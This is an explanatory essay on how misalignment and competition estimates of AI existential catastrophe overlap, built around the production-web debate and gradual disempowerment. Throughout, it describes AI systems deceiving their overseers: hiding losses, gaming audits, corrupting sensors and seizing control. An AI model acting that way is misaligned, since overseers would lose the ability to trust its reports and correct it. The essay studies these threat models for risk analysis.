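# Double counting between misalignment and competitive AI catastrophe estimates

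## What the two categories mean and when their probabilities can be added

Researchers who study the long-run dangers of artificial intelligence often estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's power or prospects. Many also divide that probability by cause. Two of these causes are misalignment, where AI systems do not do what people intended, and competition, where rivalry between firms or states pushes them to deploy AI, or to hand decisions to it, sooner than is safe. Adding the probabilities for these two causes is often a mistake, because both figures cover some of the same futures.

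In a hypothetical case, a firm called Alder has built a system that runs freight, power trading and procurement for other companies. In testing, Alder's engineers find that the system sometimes conceals losses from its supervisors. Fixing this would take eight months, but a rival, Birch, plans to launch in six weeks. Alder's directors expect whichever firm launches first to keep the market, so they launch without fixing it. Over the following years, ministries and armies adopt the system and the concealment continues. By the time anyone understands what has happened, the system controls so much that people can never regain control.

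This is one catastrophe that fits both categories. It fits misalignment because people would have kept control if the system had reported its losses, as Alder wanted. It also fits competition because Alder would have spent the eight months if Birch had not existed.

A misalignment catastrophe is an existential catastrophe that would not have happened if AI systems had done what the people deploying them intended. A competitive catastrophe is one that would not have happened without competitive pressure on firms, states or other groups to deploy AI or hand decisions to it. The Alder case meets both definitions, so it is a mixed scenario, in which misaligned systems and competitive pressure are both necessary causes.

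The two categories overlap because misalignment is a property of AI systems, a mismatch between what they do and what their deployers wanted, while competition is a condition of the world around those systems. A single catastrophe can require both, so finding that one contributed does not rule out the other.

### Structural risk

Much of the confusion comes from a third term, structural risk. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to sorting AI risks into misuse, where people use AI unethically or maliciously, and accidents, where systems behave in unintended ways. They argued that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that malfunctioned, and proposed adding a structural perspective. Structural risk now commonly means risk that arises from incentives and interactions among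 many actors, with no single system or person at fault. Competitive catastrophe is the main example relevant here. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) repeats the objection and explicitly classes misalignment as a kind of accident.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish the perspectives by what one would change to prevent the harm. To prevent misuse, one would change a malicious person's motives or access, and to prevent accidents, an engineer's competence or caution. A structural analysis assumes that in many situations, changing any one agent would leave the risk about the same. Similarly, after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than who set it off.

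Their real example resembles Alder on a smaller scale. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars was in a fatal crash. Commentators first blamed a brittle vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that over-sensitive braking would make the car look bad beside competitors' vehicles. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. The crash can be classed as an accident, based on what happened in the car, or as a structural failure, based on the pressures within the company and its market.

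Not every structural case overlaps in this way. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also describe AI that helps states track one another's missile submarines. A state that fears losing its ability to retaliate then has a reason to strike early in a crisis, even though every system works as intended. Because "structural" is a broader category than "competitive", the resulting war would count as a competitive catastrophe, as defined above, only if rivalry drove the states to deploy the tracking systems.

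*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with Jess Whittlestone, follows Zwetsloot and Dafoe in treating structure primarily as a way of looking at risks rather than a class of them. The post argues that if structure is only a way of looking at risks, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk from AI is structural, because any risk can be looked at that way. One can still ask how much structural causes contribute to a particular risk, or how much a change of incentives would reduce it.

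David Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, classes the large majority of existential risk from AI as "structural". He warns that this does not mean "not caused by out-of-control AI", and observes that even the doom stories of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for worrying about misaligned superintelligence, are full of races and of teams cutting corners on safety. On this usage, two researchers might agree about every future, yet one could call 90% of the risk structural and the other could call 90% of it misalignment, so adding their shares would give 180%.

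The meaning of "accident" also shifts within *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*. The post begins by defining accident risks as risks from systems behaving in unintended ways. Later it describes stories in which competition leads capable, well-meaning people to cede control to AI step by step. It introduces these as alignment failure stories but classes them as disjoint from accidents (no outcome can be both) because nobody in them is incompetent. Many of these stories would count as accidents under the first definition, but none would if an accident requires incompetence.

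### The addition rule

Write M for the event that a misalignment catastrophe happens within some stated period, and C for the event that a competitive catastrophe does. The probability that at least one of these descriptions comes true is

P(M or C) = P(M) + P(C) − P(M and C).

P(M) and P(C) both include every mixed scenario, so adding them counts those scenarios twice. Subtracting the last term removes the duplicate count.

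Suppose P(M) is 20% and P(C) is 15%. Out of 100 equally likely futures, 20 end in a misalignment catastrophe and 15 in a competitive one, and adding the two probabilities gives 35%. If 10 futures are counted in both groups, only 25 distinct futures end in catastrophe, so the total probability is 25%. If every competitive catastrophe is also a misalignment catastrophe, the total is 20%, and the competition estimate adds nothing to it.

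In general, the total can be no smaller than the larger of the two probabilities and no larger than their sum (or 100%, if the sum exceeds that):

max{P(M), P(C)} ≤ P(M or C) ≤ min{1, P(M) + P(C)}.

Published figures of 20% and 15% support a total anywhere from 20% to 35%, depending on how much the two categories overlap. Multiplying the figures gives the correct overlap only if the two events are independent, in which case the overlap is 20% × 15% = 3% and the total is 32%. There is little reason to think they are independent, because a mixed scenario is a single event that fits both descriptions, not two unrelated disasters that happen to coincide.

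A four-cell table shows what the two published figures leave out, using the percentages from the example with ten points of overlap.

| | Competition necessary | Competition not necessary |
|---|---|---|
| **Misalignment necessary** | Mixed: Alder launches a flawed system because Birch is about to launch (10%) | Misalignment only: a developer with no rivals loses control of its system (10%) |
| **Misalignment not necessary** | Competition only: rivals give up control, step by step, to systems that each do what their owners intended (5%) | Neither: no existential catastrophe, or one with other causes, such as deliberate misuse (75%) |

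The cells are disjoint, so 10%, 10% and 5% add up to 25% without correction. P(M) is the total of the top row, and P(C) is the total of the left column. If a paper reports only these totals, 20% and 15%, readers can't work out the individual cells. Reporting the size of the mixed cell as well would be enough to recover the others.

Epidemiologists have known about this problem for decades. In *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, Rothman and Greenland (2005) give hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer: 12 cases per 100,000 person-years among people who both smoke and drink, 3 among those who only drink, and 4 among those who only smoke. Without smoking, the rate among people who do both would fall from 12 to 3, so 75% of their cases are attributable to smoking. Without alcohol, it would fall from 12 to 4, so 67% are attributable to alcohol. The shares add up to more than 100%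 because some cases needed both exposures and are counted in both shares. Rothman and Greenland note that with more interacting causes, the sum has no upper limit.

*On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023) uses an example that matches the four cells almost exactly. Of 35 lung cancers in a hypothetical cohort exposed to both asbestos and smoke, 1 would have occurred anyway, 9 needed only the smoking, 4 needed only the asbestos and 21 needed both. Removing smoking prevents 30 cases and removing asbestos prevents 25, which add up to 55 out of 35, or 157%. (The manuscript has 147% because it gives 25 out of 35 as 61% instead of 71%.) Each count is a good estimate of what one intervention would achieve, but their sum doesn't estimate anything, because it counts twice the 21 cases that needed both exposures.

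The same error can occur when subtracting shares of risk. Rothman and Greenland describe a dispute over a 1970s claim that workplace exposures cause as much as 40% of cancer. Critics added up the shares for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and concluded that far less than 40% was left for workplace exposures. Their reasoning fails because a single cancer can have both a dietary and an occupational cause. For the same reason, we can't conclude that competition is a minor danger just because misalignment already accounts for most of the risk.

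Careful people may arrive at such different shares partly because they take different conditions as given. Rothman and Greenland retell an example about chickens. Some strains of fowl develop yellow shanks when they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one and concludes that it is genetic. Another farmer keeps only the susceptible strain, feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, and concludes that the trait comes from diet. Each notices the factor that varies on the farm. Similarly, an analyst who takes a race between AI developers as given will see alignment as deciding the outcome, while one who takes flawed systems as given will see the race as deciding it.

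### Cases that "would not have happened without" handles badly

The definitions above rest on a counterfactual, and counterfactuals are problematic when either of two causes would have been enough. Pearce and Greenland discuss patients who fall ill if exposed to one factor, the other, or both. In an equivalent AI case, a misaligned system seizes power in 2040 and would have done so with or without a race. In the same world, competition would have led states to surrender control to perfectly obedient systems by 2045. Correcting the misalignment would only delay humanity's loss of power by five years, and removing the competition would not prevent the 2040 takeover. If "it" means any existential catastrophe, neither cause was necessary, so the definitions wrongly place the takeover in the bottom right cell, alongside the futures in which nothing went wrong.

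Rothman and Greenland's definition of a cause includes factors without which the disease would have occurred only at some later time. Under this definition, the 2040 case is a misalignment catastrophe again. But nearly every misalignment catastrophe would also become a mixed scenario, because races speed up deployment and nearly any AI catastrophe would have come later without one. It seems better to read the definitions as being about a particular catastrophe, the takeover of 2040, and to say that competition is not a necessary cause if the catastrophe would only have come later without it. Other readings are defensible, but an author has to choose one, because the size of the mixed cell depends on it.

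### Making categories that add

Adding the probabilities of the two categories requires a priority rule, a stated rule that puts each mixed scenario in exactly one category. With the figures in the table, assigning mixed scenarios to misalignment gives 20% for misalignment and 5% for competition, while assigning them to competition gives 10% and 15%. The total is 25% either way, so the choice of rule changes only the apparent importance of each cause. A commenter under Krueger's post offers a similar rule for separating accidents from misuse. If someone tries to use AI to become dictator but fails to align it, the commenter counts the result as an accident because the would-be dictator's aims made no difference to the outcome.

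Lists of scenarios often come without any such rule. AI Impacts' *Scenarios and supporting arguments* has one entry for malign AI agents that control the future and another for destructive competition between many actors, and gives no guidance on where the Alder case would go. This is a problem only when someone assigns a probability to each entry and adds them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) instead treats race dynamics as an amplifier that makes misuse, misalignment and systemic risks all more likely, so competition has no separate probability to add.

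In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) list autonomous misalignment and competitive deployment as separate pathways, but call them "neither mutually exclusive nor assumed independent" and decline to combine them into a number. They add probabilities only across a different division, between existential outcomes that come with a civilization-scale catastrophe and those that come without one, for instance through a gradual loss of human agency. These two probabilities can be added because no future belongs to both groups, even if the causes within each group overlap. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, draws a related line between decisive catastrophes, which are abrupt, and accumulative ones, which build up from smaller disruptions. Divisions like these can produce a sound total, but they don't show how much of it is due to misalignment, since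 misaligned systems and competitive pressure can appear in either group.

### Three reasons a plain sum can fail

Double counting means adding two sub-estimates (probabilities for single categories within a larger total) that both include the same possible catastrophe. Engineers face the same problem when they estimate the chance that a plant will fail by combining many sets of component failures. According to the Electric Power Research Institute's *CSA Tutorial* (2026), the resulting error is very small when the probabilities are below 1 in 1,000, but can be significant when events with a probability above 0.1 appear in many of the sets. Both figures in the example above are over 0.1. Even with small probabilities, though, mixed scenarios can cause a large relative error. Adding two independent risks of 1 in 1,000 causes almost no error because they coincide only about once in a million,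 but adding two sub-estimates of 1 in 1,000 that describe the same scenario gives twice the correct total.

A shared cause is a factor, such as the intensity of a race, that raises the probability of both kinds of catastrophe, so treating them as independent gives the wrong overlap. NASA's *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training* gives the standard engineering example: two valves of similar design, with the same workload and surroundings, are more likely to fail together than their separate failure rates suggest. Researchers can use numerical models of a race to estimate the size of the effect. Even without such a model, a shared cause is a reason to distrust the 3% overlap calculated by multiplying the two probabilities.

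Pre-emption means that one catastrophe happens first and prevents the other. Medical statisticians call such events competing risks. *Composite end points and competing risks analysis* gives the example of a patient who dies of cancer during a trial that counts heart attacks, and so can no longer have one.

The effect on a sum can be large. *Overestimation of the probability of death on peritoneal dialysis* reports how many patients left a form of dialysis over five years by dying, transferring to another form, or receiving a transplant. The usual method, applied to each exit separately, gave 50%, 59% and 39%, which add up to 148%. It overestimated the risk of death because it treated the 200 patients who had transferred or received a transplant as if they were still as likely to die on the original treatment as those who remained on it. Treating each exit as ruling out the other two lowered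 the figures to 30%, 32% and 26%, which add up to 100% when combined with the 12% of patients still alive on the original treatment.

Forecasts about AI can contain the same error even when they include no mixed scenarios. Suppose an author puts misalignment catastrophe at 20%, and purely competitive catastrophe at 15% of the futures without a misalignment catastrophe. The 15% applies only to the remaining 80% of futures, so it adds 12 percentage points, and the total is 32%, not 35%.

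## The production web: one story read as a coordination failure and as misalignment

Alder was invented to fit both categories. Researchers have disagreed about how to classify a longer story, the production web, from Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Critch, an AI researcher, presented it as a way humanity could die out with no single person or machine to blame. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that it was a story about misaligned AI.

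### How the web forms

In Critch's first version, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology firms turn it into management software, which reads a company's cash flows, workflows and messages to recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can direct their staff without them. It replaces managers at many levels, sometimes including chief executives, and companies that don't make this change start to fall behind their competitors.

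The most automated companies also negotiate fastest, so they increasingly trade with one another. Together with robotic factories that can build almost anything, they form a web that needs nothing from other companies. Within a few years, software and robots replace the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages. Each company roughly maximizes production in its sector. Much of the later argument depends on Critch's added detail that each company's true objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters, which early training tuned toward productive business practices.

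At first people do well, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. The companies stop using human-run banks, which are too slow, and regulators lose the paper trail. Nobody can make a legal case against the companies, because antitrust policy measures harm by consumer welfare. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, nobody can shut down the facilities, because they are too well defended and people depend on them too much for basic needs. The companies then deplete or destroy farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

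Critch explained in the comments how he imagined the boards losing control. At first the automated chief executive meets regularly with its board, which corrects it. The board then decides that these meetings slow the company down, and tells the system to act without them. The system may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but none manages to negotiate a halt.

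### Robust agent-agnostic processes

Critch retold the story with the roles changed, and people die out in every version. In one, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, so the stricter ones have to loosen theirs or fall behind. In a much faster version, software agents trading in a new digital currency begin covering the Earth with factories in the second year.

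Critch calls the common element a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends toward the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person gets distracted, the others keep going and that person catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can take the lead along the way. Critch notes that it may be easier to talk the whole group out of the restaurant than to talk one member out of it.

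In the production web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. Critch describes it as a control loop in which faster producers displace slower ones, eventually including humans, whichever jobs go first. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop the concept, said that it applies where roles and market structure explain the outcome better than particular firms' choices do. One would then ask whether there are monopolies, how regulation works and whether unions exist.

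Critch explains the extinction in two ways. One is that many agents each played a significant part and none was primarily responsible. The other is that competitive pressure gradually took control away from humans and then drove them extinct. He considers the two explanations compatible, like chemical and biological descriptions of the same body. The first suggests giving every agent strong preferences against human extinction, and the second suggests making the competition less intense. He thinks both remedies are valuable and arguably necessary.

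Critch makes the same point about a flash war, in which two countries threaten each other with all-out retaliation and one country's attack-detection system malfunctions. The war is an accident, but it also depends on the practice of deterring threats with threats. He says that "harmful accident" and "harmful RAAP" are not mutually exclusive, so probabilities for the two can overlap.

### Christiano's objection

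Christiano thought that good single-single alignment, where one AI system does what its one user or owner wants, would prevent the catastrophe in the production web. He asked why a company would pursue production at all if its systems were aligned with its shareholders. An aligned company would also automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could, but its resources would remain available to its owners. Competition explains why companies invest so much, but not why the owners never get anything back. If a system values production for its own sake, either someone who wanted production only as a means delegated to that system, which is ordinary misalignment, or some new goal has emerged from the web as a whole. Critch hadn't said what such a goal would be or how it would arise.

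He also asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain the danger to the board. Even if every other company were out of control, that executive's company would want human help to avoid a disaster that would also hurt its owners. If food and oxygen were running short, aligned systems should put as much effort into securing them as into factories and electricity.

Christiano also argued that companies that care about people would lose out only very slowly to companies that reinvest everything. Suppose the average owner saves 99% of income and one owner saves 95%, spending the rest on human welfare. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the second owner's share would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to saving, the loss is only about 31%, because the second owner's wealth still grows about 6,900-fold. Either way, a small fraction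 of such an economy could keep everyone safe and comfortable. Christiano accepted that competition might do harm through war or a scramble for resources in space, but he thought the discussion should then be about treaties, and that it would hardly matter whether managers or engineers lost their jobs first.

Another commenter objected that companies today are supposed to maximize share value, which isn't the same as benefiting shareholders. A company can raise its share price by poisoning the place where its shareholders live, or by ruining another company whose shares they also hold. This point helps Critch somewhat, because a system could faithfully pursue an ordinary corporate goal and still harm the company's owners. But it doesn't explain why the owners would let the system pursue that goal until they died.

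### Critch's replies

Critch answered that Christiano was using "aligned" as a yes-or-no term, whereas he himself meant a matter of degree. He thought it unsafe to treat a value very close to 1 as exactly 1, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero, while 1 stays at 1. The comparison works only if small errors compound without correction, and in his story the boards have given up the meetings where they would have corrected such errors.

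On this view the automated chief executive is highly aligned, in the sense that it keeps the board satisfied given the competition it faces. The board knowingly trades some of that alignment for speed. Critch called this a bargaining failure, a term he said he should have used more often in the post. In his account, the companies manage to agree on simple objectives, such as raising production, but not on complicated ones, such as safeguarding human values. He agreed that supporting humans would take very few resources in the long run, but thought that ignoring human values could bring a considerable advantage early on, while several powers were competing.

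Critch expected technology companies to pay for alignment because they want products that do what they ask, so he thought an additional researcher would do more good by working on cooperation. He said that if humanity survived, most of the credit would belong to progress on bargaining and governance, and he suggested measuring that credit with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit. Christiano doubted that commercial incentives would be enough, because he thought many customers would be reasonably happy with a misaligned system that appeared to do a good job and passed its audits.

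Christiano was willing to treat alignment as a matter of degree, but he put the systems in the story very low on the scale because they know they could do something much better for their owners and don't do it. In his view, a system that behaves well only when someone can check, while understanding that its other actions will lead to its owner's death, is a central example of what alignment research is meant to prevent.

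A third participant suggested that Critch and Christiano were imagining different check-ins. If a small team could fix the system in a couple of days, Critch could fairly call it slightly misaligned. If fixing it took a large part of the effort that went into training it, Christiano's description would be better. This seems right, and it turns part of a dispute about words into a question engineers could investigate.

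Critch also offered a variant that avoids the objection about misaligned machines. Two cultures both want to preserve human values, but a subculture within one of them comes to care more about efficient business. The subculture's companies make its parent culture richer and more threatening to the other, which lets a similar subculture grow in response. The AI systems do what the people in these subcultures want, but those people's aims are incompatible with humanity's survival.

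Christiano asked why people who cared only about power would outcompete people who cared about human welfare and also invested for the future. Critch's answer drew on a suggestion by the writer Wei Dai that groups with uniform values may coordinate better than groups with mixed ones. Christiano objected that the companies in the story compete for profit, so an American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese rivals would do worse. Critch replied that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. His example shows that such companies could cooperate, but not that cooperation would favor the ones that disregard people.

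### Whether aligned systems would cooperate

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, thought Critch's argument had some merit. In her reconstruction, making a system more aligned somewhat reduces its capability, so competition pushes everyone to give up alignment, and cooperative systems could prevent this by making deals. She replied that people with aligned AI could delegate the design of cooperative AI to it, even if their initial AI was uncooperative. Uncooperative systems would also have a reason to modify themselves into cooperative ones if they saw even a small chance that their peers would do the same. She therefore thought it plausible that solving single-single alignment would be enough, but wanted more research on the question.

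Carl Shulman, a researcher who also joined the discussion, gave a political version of the argument. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined GDP of over $40 trillion and China over $14 trillion, in a world economy of over $130 trillion. Shulman argued that a handful of governments could therefore force a slowdown, and that they were few enough to negotiate with each other. If their AI advisers were aligned well enough not to lie about an approaching extermination, leaders would know they were about to die along with everyone else. He compared their motivation to the fear of nuclear war, which is stronger than the motives behind climate policy. He concluded that good single-single alignment basically blocks Critch's scenarios, and that competition matters mainly because it leads people to give inadequately aligned systems too much freedom.

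A commenter offered a version of the flash war in which the AI systems are mostly aligned. Leaders overestimate the systems' military judgment and delegate to them. The systems recommend hair-trigger threats in good faith, something triggers the threats, and the war moves too fast for anyone to stop it. Shulman found it implausible that leaders would irreversibly delegate so much to systems so bad at forecasting the result. The commenter replied that leaders might trust the systems because they were excellent at other things, and that competition could cut short the testing that would have revealed the problem.

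Economists and computer scientists have a general reason to take such cases seriously, because agents that each serve their own side can still produce an outcome that every side dislikes. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on cooperative AI, writes in a lecture outline that "(Intelligence + value alignment) still allows game-theoretic tragedies". In his example, one self-driving car threatens to tailgate another until the second car's passenger takes over and pulls aside. Both cars may be serving their own passengers well. One participant in the Critch discussion gave a more extreme example, in which two systems each put 90% of the weight on human values and 10% on controlling resources. If ruthless competition is the only stable outcome between them, they might make the Earth uninhabitable even though each is largely aligned. The same participant doubted that systems so bad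 at bargaining would acquire that much power.

None of this is evidence about how often aligned systems would fail to cooperate. Critch did estimate at least a 10% chance this century that two or more cultures would progressively give up control of their technology until humans went extinct against their will. He put the chance of a world takeover by a single power or system at about 3% at most. (He gave newer probabilities in 2024.) These figures separate catastrophes by how many powers are involved, not by cause, so the 10% shouldn't be read as the risk from competition or the 3% as the risk from misalignment. Shulman observed that the larger figure could include a rebellion by AI software from several companies or countries. Someone else's misalignment estimate might therefore also include nearly all of Critch's 10%.

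### The same events under the other label

A week after Critch's post, Christiano (2021) published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which he had written some months earlier and described as similar to Critch's in many ways. "Outer" alignment is the problem of choosing a training objective that reflects what people want. Christiano made alignment harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected, and did not offer the story as his main forecast.

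The story begins with AI systems running factories, designing weapons and choosing investments. People can no longer follow the systems' reasoning, so they judge them by results. Some early results are fraudulent: a financial adviser puts a client into a Ponzi scheme, a factory colludes with its auditors, and in a war game the drones let the enemy take a city as long as reports from the city look good. Engineers respond by penalizing frauds discovered later, auditing the auditors and adding cameras. This works for years. But the new sensors are made by AI systems whose goal is that nobody ever reports a problem. Eventually the systems corrupt or destroy the sensors, leave no trace in the reports, and kill or disempower the people who might have intervened.

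Some elements of this story already exist. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes AI systems whose output on very hard tasks is often extremely misleading, and AI reviewers that are much more likely to miss cheating when nobody tells them to look for it. Its author had not seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way. These observations support the part of the story about work that looks better than it is, but are weaker evidence about whether such systems would ever seize control.

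Competition matters throughout Christiano's story. The American government's top priority is to keep the boom going as fast as China's. People could still shut the new economy down at one stage, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. They strongly prefer safety rules that don't make them less competitive. Christiano still insisted that each machine was individually misaligned, because each searched for plans that people would approve of in hindsight, regardless of whether people got what they wanted. When someone asked what had caused the disaster, he listed several things that could have prevented it, including aligned AI and deals made in advance, so by his own account a failure to cooperate was among the causes.

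His earlier *What failure looks like* (2019) presents two problems as the most important if people fail to solve intent alignment, also called single-single alignment. In the first, AI systems become very good at improving whatever people can measure, so reported safety and profits rise while police forces hide crime and companies manipulate their customers. Investors own ever more profitable companies, but their advisers mislead them into thinking they are affecting the world, much like the bewildered boards in the production web. In the second, training produces systems that seek influence. They behave well while this is useful to them, and stop when a war or another shock causes more automation failures than people can recover from.

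Competition is again in the background, since countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. But Christiano adds that with much faster progress, the same basic problems could occur inside one AI laboratory. In that case, they might arise without a rival.

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, reviewed the two 2021 stories together. He found them similar and plausible, and noted that Critch framed his as a failure of coordination while Christiano's title framed the other as a failure of alignment. Shah thought the stories would no longer seem very likely if people eliminated either failure or made it much less serious. That is close to the definition of a mixed scenario, although it allows for a few catastrophes that need only one of the failures.

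### Where the story goes in the table

Whether a catastrophe counts as misalignment depends on what the people deploying the AI intended. A board can tell the system to work faster without check-ins while also wanting its own members to stay alive. The production web is a coordination failure if the board's instruction counts as its intention, and misalignment if its wish to survive does.

| Story and reading | Misalignment necessary? | Competition necessary? | Cell |
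|---|---|---|---|
| Production web, if "intended" covers everything the boards wanted (Christiano) | Yes | Yes, if boards would otherwise have kept control | Mixed |
| Production web, if "intended" means the boards' instructions (one reading of Critch) | No | Yes | Competition only |
| Critch's variant with power-seeking subcultures | No | Yes | Competition only |
| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | Yes | Yes, if a deal would have prevented it | Mixed |
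| *What failure looks like*, inside one laboratory | Yes | No, if the laboratory has no rivals | Misalignment only |

The production web, as Critch first told it, fits best in the mixed cell. He gave the companies opaque objectives that nobody had chosen, and when Christiano called them misaligned, he accepted the word, though he would have preferred "imperfectly aligned". A system is still misaligned when a board knowingly accepts it, as Alder's directors did. Critch's point about bargaining explains why the boards accepted such systems. He later summarized his view as a failure to cooperate on alignment, a task that requires being good at both cooperation and alignment.

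Combining estimates from authors who read the story differently can still count production webs twice. In the earlier example, 10% of futures were mixed, 10% needed only misalignment and 5% needed only competition. Suppose production webs make up 4 of the 10 mixed points. An author who follows Christiano's reading reports 20% for misalignment and 5% for pure competition. An author who reads "intended" as the boards' instructions moves those 4 points to competition and reports 16% and 9%. Each author's categories are disjoint and add up to 25%. But adding the first author's misalignment figure to the second author's competition figure gives 29%, because both figures include production webs.

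Agreeing on a definition would remove that error, but it wouldn't settle how much probability belongs in the competition-only cell. If Christiano, Kosoy and Shulman are right that aligned systems would warn their owners and help them cooperate, the cell should get almost none. They have the stronger case on the production web, because Critch never identified a cost of looking after people that was large enough to drive aligned companies out of business. Their case is weaker on war, where a threat can go wrong even if supporting humanity takes few resources. Shulman acknowledged that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks and wreck the world despite having aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

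## Gradual disempowerment: a separate risk or a form of misalignment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubt that aligned AI systems would prevent most catastrophes from competition by warning their owners in time. They describe how people could permanently lose control of the economy, culture and government without any AI system trying to seize it, and they argue that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not prevent this. Critics reply that this could happen only if the systems were misaligned, or that it would end with a few people holding all the power. The two sides partly mean different things by "aligned", so they can agree on what would happen and still count it under different categories of risk.

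### How people would lose influence

People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people have a less visible but more important influence because economies, states and cultures can't function without human work and thought. An institution that ruins the people it depends on eventually fails. AI that can replace those people removes this limit.

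In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labor for over a century. If AI does the work for less, wages shrink, households have less to spend, and companies have less reason to make what people want. A company that insists on close human oversight loses ground to competitors that don't. The economy may still grow quickly. In the milder version, people become richer while making fewer of the decisions. In the harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities.

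Governments depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. States funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to answer to them less. A government that taxed AI profits and used automated police would be in a similar position, and its police would never refuse an order. In culture, ideas that destroyed the communities holding them have tended to disappear with those communities. If AI systems also create and spread ideas, an ideology could survive even if it was fatal to people.

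These losses can make one another worse. Suppose AI causes mass unemployment, and voters get the state to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That makes up for the lost wages, but people now depend on the state for income just as the state stops depending on them for taxes. The companies can also spend their growing wealth on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

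No AI system has to plan any of this. Most of the pressure comes from competition, because people and institutions that keep humans in charge lose out to those that don't. But some has other sources. For example, Kulveit and colleagues expect people to turn to AI companions for more patience and affection than other people can give. If humanity lost control mainly through choices like these, the result might not be a competitive catastrophe, since it could happen without any rivalry.

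### What the paper assumes about alignment

Kulveit and colleagues claim that society can drift away from human interests even while each AI system follows the goals it was given. They do not make the broader assumption that anyone has solved alignment. They also use "alignment" unusually broadly, for the degree to which any system, including a whole society, satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively. They therefore write of a misaligned economy, a misaligned culture and misaligned states as well as misaligned AI.

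In that vocabulary, gradual disempowerment is misalignment by definition, because a society that leaves everyone powerless does not satisfy what humans want. It is not necessarily a misalignment catastrophe in the sense defined earlier, which depends on whether AI systems did what the people deploying them intended. A reader who classified the paper by its headings could easily put it in the wrong category.

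David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote the paper, defended a stronger version in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *David Duvenaud on why 'aligned AI' would still kill democracy* (2026). He thought civilization might head toward outcomes that nobody wanted even if researchers had made big breakthroughs and AI systems followed the goals of whoever ran them. He gave clickbait as a small-scale example. Producers know that it wastes their viewers' time, but those who make something better get fewer views. Giving each producer an aligned AI would not change that incentive.

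### Davidson's objection

Tom Davidson, who has studied how people might use AI to stage coups, replied to the paper in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he described as very rough notes. He thought the convincing versions of the scenario either rely on misalignment or end with power concentrated among a few humans. He saw gradual disempowerment as a useful way of looking at those two risks, but not as an important third risk.

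On the economy, Davidson argued that people who own capital would still receive income from it after wages disappeared, and that aligned AI could invest for them. Competition gives them no reason to let AI systems own the capital. An owner can tell an AI to make as much money as possible, leave it unsupervised, and still keep the proceeds. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them. The result would be extreme inequality, but some humans would remain very rich and would decide what culture to pay for.

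He accepted that states might neglect citizens they no longer needed, but he couldn't see how the few dozen people running the American and Chinese governments and the leading AI companies would lose power too. Like Shulman in the debate over the production web, he expected truthful AI advisers to warn these leaders and thought the leaders were few enough to negotiate. He guessed that scenarios in which all humans lose power even though alignment is solved are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a misalignment catastrophe. If those two had a combined probability of 20%, these scenarios would have a probability of about 2%.

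One of the paper's authors answered that ownership is less secure than this suggests. At the time, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advisers. Another participant pointed out that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people, so they don't explain how AI would gain power relative to humans. Davidson concluded that the rules favor the humans who are allowed to invest. The example seems to support his view that a small elite would keep its power, but it gives little reason to think anyone else would.

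A permanent oligarchy complicates any total risk estimate. An author who regards it as a drastic loss of humanity's prospects will count it as an existential catastrophe, but one who requires all humans to lose control will not. In either case, it shouldn't be counted under misalignment if the AI does what the oligarchs want.

Davidson then tried to construct the best version of the argument. In it, the AI is misaligned but does not seek power. Companies and countries compete so hard that people have to deploy systems that divert over 99% of resources to the systems' own aims and give people only a tiny amount of value. People adopt ideologies that excuse this, and stop wanting AI that tells them what they are losing. Davidson found the story coherent, but he doubted that such partial alignment would last. He thought that millions of AI researchers, thinking over 100 times as fast as people,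 would probably either improve alignment or be misaligned enough to sabotage the work.

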